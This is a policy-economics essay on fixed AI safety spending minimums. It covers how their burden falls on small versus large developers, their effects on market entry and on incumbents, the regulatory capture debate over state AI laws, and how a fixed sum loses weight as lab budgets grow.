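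Over the period, firms spent an average of between 1.34% and 3.33% of their wage bill on compliance. In 2014, the national total was $239 billion, or $289 billion including equipment. Wages are a reasonable measure for most industries because companies report that labour makes up 93% of their compliance costs, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. They would be a worse measure for an AI developer that spends heavily on computing for tests.

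The economists found that the compliance share rises with firm size, peaks at about 500 employees and then falls. If fixed costs were all that mattered, the smallest firms would have the highest share and the largest firms the lowest. In the working paper, the peak is about 40% above the share of small or large firms. In the version Trebbi and Zhang published, firms with about 500 employees have a share 47% above that of the smallest firms and 18% above that of the largest. The smallest firms therefore bear the lightest relative burden, and the largest firms' share is about 25% higher than theirs.

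The economists considered three possible causes. The first is fixed costs, which a bigger firm can spread over more employees. Large firms hire compliance officers more systematically and can handle compliance centrally, which explains why the share falls above 500 employees. The second is tiered regulation, meaning rules that apply only to firms above a certain size or are stricter for them. US securities law, for example, places many duties only on companies with publicly traded shares, which tend to be large. The third is selective enforcement, in which regulators pursue larger firms and leave small ones alone.

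Differences in the rules accounted for 97% of the gap between small and medium-sized firms, according to a statistical method developed to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of enforcement. There was little evidence of selective enforcement, since enforcement costs did not vary significantly between firms after controlling for size.

The smallest firms have a low burden largely because legislators exempted them. This complicates the claim that regulation always hurts the smallest firms most, but it is consistent with the formula F ÷ B, which applies only to developers that the rule covers. A fixed minimum without an exemption would remove the main protection that small firms have in the US data. With an exemption, the smallest developers still covered would bear the heaviest relative burden.

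The study also suggests that most of an ordinary firm's compliance spending grows with the firm, as the third part of the cost formula does. The largest firms' compliance share is only about 15% below the peak. If compliance costs were entirely fixed, a firm with 5,000 employees would have a tenth of the share of a firm with 500, assuming equal wages. The savings from size may be larger than these figures show, because the largest firms also face rules that medium-sized firms escape. Even so, a flat $20 million minimum would be much more regressive than the average mix of US rules.

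### Ability to pay or risk

Whether a regressive charge is unfair depends on how developers should share the cost. If they should contribute according to their ability to pay, a rule that takes 10% from one company and 0.1% from another is unfair. The Fortune commentary objects on these grounds that a three-person team can face the same baseline obligations as an enterprise with a thousand employees. If developers should instead pay according to the risk they create, the size of the team doesn't matter, just as a small chemical plant has to contain its poisons as securely as a large one.

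A fixed minimum matches the second principle only if every covered developer creates about the same risk. Suppose the small developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and the large developer's model, which is more capable and has more users, has a 5% chance. The expected damage is $10 million a year from the small developer and $50 million from the large one. A charge equal to the expected damage would take 5% of the small developer's budget and 0.25% of the large one's. The large developer would pay more in dollars, but the charge would still be regressive because the large developer's risk is five times as great and its budget is 100 times as great. A charge based on risk takes the same share of each developer's budget only if risk is proportional to budget.

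A developer's low budget is weak evidence that its model is harmless. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread quickly, and reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Distillation also makes capable models cheaper to build. However, the largest developers run the most powerful systems and use them in their own research, which may create dangers that no small developer's model could.

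The two principles are easier to reconcile when applied to different questions. Risk should decide how much safety work a model needs, since a model that can help someone make a nerve agent is just as dangerous when a poor company releases it. Ability to pay should help decide who funds that work. If a small developer can't afford the tests its model requires, someone else could pay for them, or the developer could withhold the model.

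## When a fixed cost keeps competitors out

A fixed safety minimum keeps a developer out of the market when it turns an expected profit into a loss, whatever share of the developer's budget it takes up. Suppose the small developer, with its $200 million budget, expects to earn $300 million a year after the cost of serving its customers. The $20 million minimum lowers its yearly profit from $100 million to $80 million, so it still enters. A developer with a $20 billion budget that expects to earn $20.01 billion stays out because the minimum turns its $10 million profit into a $10 million loss, even though $20 million is only 0.1% of its budget.

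The minimum therefore keeps out only firms that would make a profit without it but not with it. The number of such firms depends on how thin profits are, which depends on how many competitors share the market.

### How many developers a market can hold

Economists often use the Cournot model to study how fixed costs keep competitors out. In its simplest version, identical firms sell identical products, each firm decides how much to sell, and the price falls in a straight line as total sales rise. Let A be the price at which nobody buys, c the cost of supplying one more unit, N the number of firms and Q their total sales. With suitable units, the price is A − Q, so a firm that sells q units earns (A − Q − c) × q before fixed costs.

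Selling one more unit brings in the margin A − Q − c, but it also lowers the price of the q units the firm already sells. The firm stops expanding when the two effects are equal, at q = A − Q − c. Since the firms are identical, Q = N × q, which gives q = (A − c) ÷ (N + 1). Each firm's profit before fixed costs is q², or

V ÷ (N + 1)², where V = (A − c)².

V measures the size of the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a more general version of this formula for firms that build products on an AI model. The general version approaches this formula as the firms' products become perfect substitutes.

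Now suppose that being in the market costs each firm K a year, for chips, training runs and researchers, and that the rule adds F. Firms keep entering until one more could not cover K + F. If we ignore for the moment that firms come in whole numbers, entry stops when V ÷ (N + 1)² = K + F, so

N + 1 = √(V ÷ (K + F)).

The rule multiplies N + 1 by √(K ÷ (K + F)), whatever the size of the market. When F is small compared with K, the proportional fall in N + 1 is about half of F ÷ K. The table shows the effect of a $20 million minimum on a market that would otherwise hold exactly five firms.

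| Yearly cost of being in the market (K) | Fall in N + 1 | Number of firms | Rise in the margin between price and unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.5% | 5 → 4.97 | 0.5% |
| $100 million | 8.7% | 5 → 4.48 | 9.5% |

At the $433 million that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2023, the fall would be 2.2%.

A fractional drop in the number of firms can be read as the probability of losing one. Suppose the formula gives a number between 5 and 6 before the rule, with every value equally likely, so the market holds five firms. The $20 million minimum then has a 3% chance of removing one of them if the entry cost K is $2 billion, and a 57% chance if K is $100 million. In most markets with expensive entry, the rule would leave the number of firms unchanged, but occasionally it would remove a competitor.

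The results depend on whether K is a yearly cost. If a firm instead pays K once, on entry, it has to compare K with the present value of the minimum in all future years. At a 10% discount rate, a minimum of $20 million a year forever has a present value of $200 million. N + 1 then falls by 4.7% if the one-off K is $2 billion, and by 42% if it is $100 million. Frontier AI is closer to the yearly case, because developers have to keep training new models to stay competitive. A company that trains one specialised model and sells it for years is closer to the one-off case.

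The falls in the table are smaller if developers would spend something on safety anyway. If they would spend 5% of K, N + 1 falls by 6.7% instead of 8.7% when K is $100 million, and doesn't fall at all when K is $2 billion.

An extra fixed cost removes more firms when products differ, because each firm faces weaker competition and more firms must leave before the survivors' profits recover. In Tsoy's version, N + 1 becomes 2 + γ × (N − 1), where γ is 1 for identical products and close to 0 for unrelated ones. With γ at 0.5 and K at $100 million, the minimum reduces a five-firm market by 0.7 of a firm, compared with 0.5 for identical products.

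The model also leaves out differences in developers' size and skill. The firms that leave will tend to be the weakest, so customers may lose less than the number of departures suggests, unless one of those firms would soon have become strong. The model also assumes that every firm with good prospects can raise the money it needs. In practice, a startup has to raise the $20 million before it has earned anything, so the rule could keep out some firms that would have been profitable.

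### When incumbents gain from a rule they also pay for

An incumbent pays the minimum too, but it may gain more than it spends if the rule removes a competitor. Salop and Scheffman (1983) named this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A dominant firm that raises its competitors' costs doesn't have to lose money first, as it would with predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss until competitors give up. It can also profit even if the competitors survive, because firms with higher costs sell less. Salop and Scheffman mention product standards and government regulation among the possible means, and note that a mandatory standard may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

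Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. The dominant firm gains if the strategy raises the price it can get for its current output by more than it raises its average cost. Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, and a 1% price rise reduces total demand by 1% and increases the fringe's supply by 2%. By their formula, each dollar added to the fringe's marginal cost then raises the price by 44 cents, so the dominant firm gains if its average cost rises by less than 44 cents.

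A duty to monitor every conversation would work this way, since it makes each additional answer more expensive. A fixed minimum of $20 million stays the same however many answers the developer sells, so it can raise prices only by changing the number of firms. Salop and Scheffman briefly note that a large enough increase in average costs can make some fringe firms leave and others decide not to enter.

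Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, worked that route out for a fixed cost that every firm pays equally. The profit formula above shows how it works. Let V be $7.2 billion:

| Number of firms | Profit per firm before fixed costs |
|---|---|
| 4 | $288 million |
| 5 | $200 million |
| 6 | $147 million |

If the fixed cost K is $190 million, the market holds five firms and each makes a profit of $10 million a year. A $20 million minimum raises the fixed cost to $210 million, so five firms can no longer all make a profit and one leaves. The other four then make $78 million each, nearly eight times as much as before, even after paying the full $20 million. Customers pay for this through a margin between price and unit cost that is a fifth higher.

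If K is $170 million, the same rule doesn't benefit the incumbents. It cuts each of the five firms' profits from $30 million to $10 million, and none of them leaves. The minimum would have to be at least $30 million to push a firm out.

Hviid and Olczak prove that a well-chosen fixed cost always raises the surviving firms' profits if profit per firm is convex in the number of firms, meaning that each firm that leaves adds more to the remaining firms' profits than the one before. Most standard models of competition between a few firms have this property. In the table, going from six firms to five adds $53 million to each survivor's profit, and going from five to four adds $88 million. With five firms in the market, each must be making $53 million or less after fixed costs, because otherwise a sixth would have entered. A rule just costly enough to remove one firm leaves the other four with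 $88 million each after fixed costs.

An incumbent can gain even when the rule costs it more than it costs its competitors. In the $190 million example, a firm that had to spend $60 million on safety while the others spent $20 million would still make $38 million once a competitor left, up from $10 million. Hviid and Olczak also show that, in a market of two firms, a somewhat less efficient firm can exclude a more efficient one this way.

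The strategy works only if the right competitor leaves. Each of the five identical firms would like one of the others to go, but their costs don't determine which one does. Hviid and Olczak argue that a firm that pushes for a higher fixed cost signals that it intends to stay, since otherwise it would be paying to put itself out of business. That reasoning is fragile when several firms support the rule. In AI, cash reserves are probably a better guide to which firms would outlast the others. The gain also disappears if a new competitor that the rule doesn't cover, such as a foreign developer or one below the coverage threshold, replaces the firm that left.

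### Cement plants after 1990

The best field evidence comes from the cement industry, which has little in common with AI. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) studied American makers of Portland cement, the binding material in concrete, after Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. Cement is heavy and cheap, so plants sell most of it nearby, and each region is a separate market with a few producers. In 2000, about 40 firms and one government agency ran 116 plants across the country.

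The amendments are useful evidence because, for a long time, they added almost only fixed costs. Every large polluter had to get an operating permit, monitor its emissions and undergo certification testing, which the industry estimated would cost $5 million to $10 million in total. A company building a new plant also had to commission a study of its effects on local air and water, which the industry estimated would cost roughly another $5 million to $10 million. The government did not issue final limits on the newly regulated pollutants for 12 years, so the cost of making each ton of cement hardly changed during that time.

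Ryan combined data on plants, prices and quantities from 1980 to 1999 with a model in which firms decide whether to enter, leave, expand or shrink while anticipating what their competitors will do. Most of the costs behind those decisions can't be observed directly, so Ryan inferred them from the firms' behaviour, separately for the years before and after the amendments, and then simulated the industry under both sets of costs. The estimated cost of entry rose markedly after the amendments, while the other costs did not change significantly.

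In Ryan's simulations, cement producers and buyers together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion. Potential entrants lost, but incumbents gained because they faced less competition. An ordinary compliance estimate, which adds up the cost of permits and equipment, would have counted the incumbents among the losers and understated the total loss by at least $300 million. These figures exclude the benefits of cleaner air, so they don't show that the amendments were a mistake.

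The estimated increase comes from comparing two periods, so it could include the effect of anything else that made entry more expensive after 1990. Ryan's main defence is that the amendments were the most important new environmental rule for the industry in decades, and that an earlier permit rule for new plants did not change during the period.

The bigger problem with applying the cement results to AI is that the cement rule imposed an extra cost on newcomers. An established plant needed only the operating permit, while a new one also needed the study. A fixed minimum costs every covered developer the same amount each year, so an incumbent gains only if the rule removes a competitor, and otherwise loses. The cement results apply more closely to a one-time cost, such as a licence to train a developer's first frontier model, especially if the law exempts developers that already have a frontier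 model.

### Minimums for AI providers and their customers

An AI developer often sells access to its model to other companies, which adapt it and sell their own products. A safety spending minimum can apply to the developer, to these downstream companies or to both, and two recent models of this market predict different effects.

In Tsoy's model, one provider serves several downstream firms of equal size, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The firms lose money when there are accidents, such as the chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to pay for, knowing that it can charge more for a safer model. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add using its own data.

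Without a rule, each downstream firm tops up the provider's safety work to a target level. If the target is 100 and the provider contributes 40, each firm adds 60. If a rule requires the provider to contribute 70, each firm adds only 30 and the total is still 100. If the rule requires 120, the firms add nothing and the total is 120. A minimum on the provider therefore never lowers total safety investment, but a moderate one may only change who pays for it.

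A minimum on the downstream firms raises safety if it exceeds their target and otherwise has no effect. If either minimum is strict enough, the provider leaves the market because its fees no longer cover its costs, or the downstream firms stop using the model.

Tsoy's minimum is close to a spending rule, since the cost of safety training rises in proportion to the amount of data. But the main model has only one provider and identical downstream firms, so it can't show whether small developers would leave before large ones. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday errors, not catastrophic risks.

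*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak safety minimum on downstream developers alone can make products less safe. In the simplest version of the analysis, one provider brings a model to some level of safety, and one specialist adapts the model and can make it safer. Revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety improvement it makes.

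If they split the revenue equally, each improves safety by 0.25 when there is no rule. The final level is 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. Now suppose the specialist must reach at least 0.49, which looks harmless because the product is already safer than that. The provider can stop working on safety altogether, since the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway:

| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 |
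|---|---|---|---|
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Provider's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

With an equal revenue split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 also lowers safety. At 0.38, safety falls by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak minimum on the specialist lowers safety under any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

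The two models differ on whether the specialist's safety work replaces the provider's or adds to it. Tsoy's downstream firms aim for a total level of safety, so they make up for whatever the provider leaves undone. The specialist in the other model adds a fixed amount of safety, however much the provider has done, so when the provider does less, the product is less safe unless the law requires the specialist to do more. Neither assumption is right for all safety work. A company can add its own filter for harmful answers if the provider's is weak, but it probably can't tell whether the underlying model has learned to deceive its testers.

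The specialist's profit matters for entry, and a minimum of 0.49 takes almost all of it. The specialist is also the company more likely to be small. An additional fixed cost of more than 0.0049 would make it leave unless the provider took back some of the safety work.

In the last column of the table, by contrast, suitable minimums on both companies double safety, and both make more money than they would with no rule. Each company wants the other to invest more, but neither can trust a promise to do so unless the law makes it binding, because whoever moves last gains by doing less. So in this model both companies would support a strict rule, even though neither is trying to exclude a competitor.

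### When only the incumbent has to be careful

A safety requirement can also make entry easier, if it falls on the incumbent and not on the entrant. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an incumbent and an entrant that each train a model on their own data. Each company labels part of its data for performance and part for safety, and the two goals conflict to some degree. The incumbent must meet a stricter safety standard, because large companies attract more public attention and some laws apply only to companies that train with a lot of computing power.

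An entrant that faces no safety standard can match the incumbent's performance with a finite amount of data, even if the incumbent has infinite data, because the incumbent has to give up some performance for safety and more data can't win it back. When the incumbent has little data, the entrant needs just as much. Once the incumbent's data passes a certain size, the amount the entrant needs grows more slowly, as the incumbent's data to the power 0.75 under a typical estimate of how language models improve with data. At that rate, a 16-fold increase in the incumbent's data raises the amount the entrant needs only 8-fold, and eventually that amount stops growing altogether.

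The entrant's advantage comes entirely from the difference between its standard and the incumbent's. As the two standards converge, the performance gap the entrant can exploit shrinks, and each halving of that gap multiplies the data the entrant needs by about 8 at first and about 15 later. A minimum that applies equally to all developers would remove this advantage, while one that applies only to large developers would preserve it.

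Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, since entrants succeed by being less careful. They also assume that safety work lowers performance, which is true when it makes a model refuse too many harmless questions but not when it better protects the model's weights. Their standard requires a level of safety rather than an amount of spending. If a company met a spending minimum through work that didn't affect its model's performance, it would give entrants no opening.

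Fewer competitors could even be an advantage if competition makes developers rush. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence, by the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, which suggests that competition may lead firms to put speed ahead of safety. But that doesn't make a fixed minimum a sensible way to reduce the number of firms, because it removes those with the thinnest profits, which aren't necessarily the most reckless.

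### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means an industry, or some of the companies in it, gets the rules written for its own benefit. Startups and their investors have made this accusation about AI safety laws for several years. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and damaging startups in the process. Anthropic had just supported California's SB 53, and it later supported the Illinois bill requiring a yearly audit.

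Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue and that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. State senator Scott Wiener had similarly defended an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

The exemption is the stronger part of Amodei's reply. Suppose the required tasks in Illinois cost a company $10 million a year. For a company just above the revenue line, that is at most 2% of revenue, and it would drive the company out of the market only if its expected profits would otherwise be less than $10 million a year. A startup below the line doesn't pay for the audit. So the present state laws seem unlikely to exclude many competitors directly.

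The point about customers is weaker. A provider has good reason not to ruin the companies that buy from it, but in Laufer and colleagues' example, a weak minimum on the specialist raises the provider's profit by almost a third while the specialist loses nearly everything. That result would be a fair objection to a law that put its duties on downstream companies, but the three state laws put their main duties on the developers of frontier models.

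Startups also worried about SB 1047's indirect effects. Many build on models that larger companies release for anyone to download, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz argued that legal duties would discourage those releases. A revenue exemption for startups does not address this concern. The provider's exit in Tsoy's model has the same effect, since a rule on one large company leaves many smaller ones without a product. The size of the effect would depend on the cost and legal risk to the company releasing the model, and both are probably small for a duty such as publishing a safety framework.

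In 2024 OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, so the dispute was not simply between incumbents and newcomers. Anthropic, which had a much smaller budget than Meta, concluded after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. If the bill had been an effective way to exclude competitors, the largest companies should have found it the most attractive, because a fixed cost takes the smallest share of their budgets.

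That doesn't clear Anthropic, since a company can profit from a rule that burdens it more than its competitors. Anthropic had also published a safety framework in 2023, so a law requiring one would cost it little. This matches Salop and Scheffman's example of a standard that is almost free for the company that wants it. But a company that believed frameworks reduce risk would also have adopted one early and asked for a law, if only to keep competitors from saving money by going without one. Hviid and Olczak sensibly advise regulators to be suspicious when firms seem to argue against their own interests, but suspicion is only a reason to examine the rule.

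It is easier to establish how the rule affects entry than why a company supports it. A regulator can ask which firms would pay, how close they are to breaking even, and who would take their customers if they left. A $20 million minimum with no exemption would do badly on this test in any part of the industry where a competitive model costs $100 million a year or less. The state laws do much better, mainly because their heaviest duties apply only above a revenue threshold, which spares the companies that are easiest to keep out of the market.

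## How a fixed amount loses weight as budgets grow

A $20 million minimum can be a serious obstacle for a new developer and a trivial expense for the same company a few years later. If the budget multiplies by g each year and the minimum stays the same, the relative burden after t years is

r(t) = r₀ ÷ gᵗ,

where r₀ is the burden at the start. The burden halves every ln 2 ÷ ln g years, which is the time the budget takes to double. With g at 2.4, a burden of 1% halves in about nine and a half months. After three years the budget is almost 14 times as large, and the burden is about 0.07%.

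A higher minimum doesn't slow the decline. If the legislature had set the minimum at $40 million instead of $20 million, the burden would fall to any given level only nine and a half months later.

### Growth rates for training costs and laboratory spending

The figure of 2.4 comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which estimated what developers had paid since 2016 to train the models that used the most computing. Its 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 2.0 to 2.9. The rate has since risen to 3.5, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. That is roughly consistent with two other figures on the same page. The computing used to train frontier language models grows 5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, so the cost should grow by about 5 ÷ 1.49,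 or 3.4.

Training cost covers one model, while a laboratory's total spending also includes salaries, experiments that never become products, and the computing that serves customers. You found that computing and infrastructure spending grows 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. OpenAI's research budget grew more slowly, about 2.5-fold from 2024 to 2025. Its total spending will grow about 2.3-fold in 2026 if the earlier estimate of $80 billion is right.

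| What grows | Growth per year (g) | A fixed sum's share halves in | A 1% share after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total spending, 2025 to 2026 (rough estimate) | 2.3 | 10 months | 0.08% |
| Training cost, 2024 estimate | 2.4 | 9.5 months | 0.07% |
| OpenAI's research budget, 2024 to 2025 | 2.5 | 9.1 months | 0.06% |
| OpenAI's computing spending | 3 | 7.6 months | 0.04% |
| Training cost, 2026 estimate | 3.5 | 6.6 months | 0.02% |
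| Anthropic's computing spending | 4 | 6 months | 0.02% |

To calculate the relative burden, g should be the growth of the research budget, so the OpenAI figure of 2.5 is the closest match, though it covers only one company and one year. The cost of a single training run can outgrow the budget for a while if the developer spends a growing share of it on its biggest model, but not forever, because a run can't cost more than the whole budget.

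According to Anthropic's own figures, $20 million was 4.6% of what the company spent on computing and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and $20 million was 0.05% of that.

Growth this fast has to slow down. Growing 4-fold a year for two more years would take Anthropic from $40 billion to $640 billion, while capital spending on AI by all companies together is only approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The supply of chips suggests a more sustainable rate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 49% more performance each year, so spending on chips must be growing roughly 1.7-fold a year. The leading laboratories can outgrow that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. At a g of 1.7, a fixed minimum's share would still halve every 16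 months, and the slowdown wouldn't restore the share it had already lost.

### Share of the budget, work bought and risk covered

A falling share doesn't prove that a developer is doing less for safety. The same $20 million may buy more work each year, and whether that work is enough depends on what has happened to the risk. Suppose that the price of a unit of safety work falls by a factor of d each year, and that the amount of work it takes to hold the risk at today's level grows by a factor of k. After t years, three things have changed:

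| Yardstick | Change after t years |
|---|---|
| The minimum's share of the budget | Divided by gᵗ |
| The amount of safety work it buys | Multiplied by dᵗ |
| That work relative to the work the risk calls for | Multiplied by (d ÷ k)ᵗ |

The budget's growth rate appears only in the top row. If d is larger than k, a minimum can therefore become trivial to the company that pays it while covering more of the risk each year. If k is larger than d, the minimum covers less of the risk each year even though it buys more work.

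There is good evidence that d is large for some kinds of work. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way, at different dates, to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

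The rate varies a lot. Roodman and Bye found a fall of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The fall is fastest when a level of performance has just been reached, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

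These are mostly prices charged to customers, whereas a developer that tests its own models pays only the underlying cost. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium when they first reach a level of performance, which would make early prices fall faster than costs. Nils Lehr objected in a comment on the article that investors are subsidising users, which would have the same effect. So 13 is probably too high a value of d for a developer's internal testing, though nobody has published a better one.

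A more serious limitation is that the fall applies to a level of ability that some model has already reached. The fall helps when a cheap model can do the work, such as reading another model's answers and flagging the dangerous ones. But a safety test of a new model has to run the new model. *The Price of Progress* reports that frontier-level models have become more expensive to run, even as the price of each token (a short piece of text) has fallen, so d could be below 1 for that part of the testing.

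Human work hardly gets cheaper. Suppose a round of testing costs $1 million in AI time and $1 million in experts' time, so that a $20 million minimum buys ten rounds. If each year AI time becomes 13 times cheaper and experts' pay rises by 5%, a round costs about $1.1 million after two years, nearly all of it for the experts. The minimum then buys 18 rounds, less than twice as many as before, even though AI time has become 169 times cheaper.

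Over the same two years, the large developer's $20 billion budget would grow to $125 billion at a g of 2.5, and the minimum's share would fall from 0.1% to 0.016%, even though the company would do more testing. Whether the public is safer depends on k, the rate at which the testing that the models require grows. If it grows by 20% a year, from ten rounds to about 14, the 18 rounds are more than enough. If it grows 5-fold a year, as training compute does, the models need 250 rounds and the minimum pays for 7% of them.

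Nobody has measured k, and the usual indicators of AI progress suggest different rates at which it might grow. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while the computing used to develop them has multiplied. Danger could still rise suddenly while scores rise steadily, for instance if a model becomes able to guide a novice through building a weapon.

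Cheaper AI is also part of the reason budgets grow. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of computing is falling quickly but usage is rising faster, so total spending keeps climbing. The fall in prices lets $20 million buy more safety work, but it also helps shrink that amount's share of the budget.

### How chip-hours, staff and set tasks age

Rules that each cost $20 million at the start drift apart as technology changes, particularly once AI systems do part of the safety research.

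| Form of the minimum | What happens to its weight | When AI systems do part of the research |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million a year | Falls as fast as the budget grows | Buys more work, if the regulator values AI time at cost |
| 10 million hours a year on a named chip | Falls as fast as total computing grows, which is faster | Supports more work per hour as software improves |
| 50 safety researchers | Falls only as fast as the company hires | No longer measures effort well |
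| One audit a year | Depends on auditors' fees and standards | Paperwork becomes cheap, independent judgement less so |

A minimum in computing hours can lose weight faster than one in dollars. Suppose the rule requires 10 million hours a year on Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts often use as a unit of computing. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At that capacity, it could supply the year's minimum in less than seven hours. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could do it in under three. If the price of H100-level performance keeps falling at the present rate, the cost of those hours would also fall, from $20 million to about $6 million after three years.

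The legislature could require hours on whatever chips the developer uses for its own research. Each hour would then do more as the chips improved. If a chip-hour still cost $2, the minimum would lose weight at about the same rate as one in dollars. (Coverage thresholds in training compute go out of date for similar reasons.)

An hour of computing can also support more AI work than it used to. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of computing therefore rose by almost 80%. A safety team that relies on agents would benefit even if its chip allocation stayed the same.

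A staff minimum loses weight more slowly than a fixed dollar amount, because companies don't triple their headcount every year as easily as their spending on chips. Salaries also tend to rise, so the rule's cost in dollars rises with them. But headcount is becoming a worse measure of how much work gets done. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't continue for long, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year, but it shows how much the resources behind one researcher can change. A developer could keep 50 people on its safety team but give them few agents and little computing power, while giving its capabilities researchers a great deal of both.

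Agents also make it easier to inflate the spending reported under the dollar rule, because a developer could value its safety team's agents at the prices it charges customers, as it could with internal chip-hours.

Human staff are not yet redundant. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Kelly Hong tested six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Requiring a minimum number of people therefore still provides something that spending on agents doesn't, though the requirement would become harder to justify if agents reached that standard.

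The spending guaranteed by a required task can change over time, depending on the task. AI systems can already draft a safety framework or a transparency report, so the cost of producing these documents may fall close to zero, and the requirement would then guarantee almost no spending. An audit keeps more of its cost if the auditor has to examine a growing company and form an independent opinion. The Illinois law doesn't list the tests an auditor must use, so audits can become more demanding without a new statute, but auditors can also keep using tests that no longer suit new models.

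### The truck insurance minimum since 1980

Legislatures can't always agree to change a sum once they've set it, and American trucking insurance is an example. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980, which deregulated the industry, required most interstate carriers of ordinary freight to have at least $750,000 of liability insurance. Congress hasn't raised the minimum since, as Lockridge (2026) points out in *Bill in House Would Raise Minimum Insurance for Motor Carriers*.

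Lawmakers meant the minimum to make trucks safer as well as to compensate victims. *Amendment Offered by Mr. García of Illinois* (García, 2026) quotes the 1980 House report, which said higher financial responsibility would encourage carriers to improve the safety of their equipment. A year earlier, a national commission had recommended a minimum of $1 million, or another sum large enough for insurers to insist on regular on-site inspections. It also wanted the minimum "to be updated regularly". Congress chose a lower sum and didn't provide for updates.

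According to the amendment's figures, $750,000 in 1980 was equivalent to $5.81 million in 2025 after adjusting for medical costs. The minimum therefore lost 87% of its value over 45 years, as medical costs rose an average of 4.7% a year. An AI safety minimum would shrink by the same proportion relative to research budgets in about 27 months if those budgets grew 2.5-fold a year, or in about 20 months if they grew 3.5-fold a year, the growth rate of training costs.

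The comparison is inexact because the trucking figure measures what the money can buy for an injured person, while the AI figure measures required spending as a share of a developer's budget. The trucking minimum is also an amount of insurance cover, for which the carrier pays only the premium. That fixed sum buys less care every year, but $20 million of AI safety spending may buy more. The two cases are more alike on risk. The Office of Congressman García argues that trucks have become larger and heavier, leading to more crashes and a higher death rate, so the same sum has to cover a greater danger.

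Attempts to raise the trucking insurance minimum have failed for reasons that would probably apply to AI as well. In 2020 the House transportation committee voted 37 to 27 to raise it to $2 million (FreightWaves, *House lawmakers vote to raise mandatory insurance coverage to $2 million*). In 2021 the full House passed a highway bill with the same increase by 221 votes to 201 (FreightWaves, *House Democrats succeed in boosting trucking insurance to $2 million*), but the increase never became law.

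Small carriers are among the main opponents of an increase. OOIDA, an association of truckers who own their vehicles, told a Senate committee that trial lawyers would pursue unnecessary increases that "will destroy small trucking businesses". A uniform sum burdens the smallest firms most, so they have the strongest reason to resist an increase, even one the largest firms could easily pay. A legislature trying to raise an AI minimum to keep up with the leading developers' budgets would meet the same resistance from every small developer the rule covers.

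Representative Jesús García's May 2026 amendment would raise the trucking minimum to $5 million and have the government adjust it every five years for medical inflation. It was proposed for a highway bill that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2026) approved by 62 votes to 2. The figure from 1980 still applies, and the increase would take effect only a year after Congress enacted it.

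### Why adjusting for consumer prices barely helps

The European Union's Solvency II directive of 2009 requires every insurer to hold a minimum amount of capital, which depends on its business but cannot fall below a floor set in euros. Every five years the EU raises the floor in line with consumer prices, unless they have risen by less than 5%. In 2021 the floor for life insurers rose from €3.7 million to €4 million. The next revision is due in 2026.

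A fixed floor works reasonably well in an industry that grows slowly. If an insurer's business grows by 5% a year and its floor doesn't change, the floor falls to half its original share of the business in 14 years. If the floor rises by 3% a year with prices, that takes 36 years.

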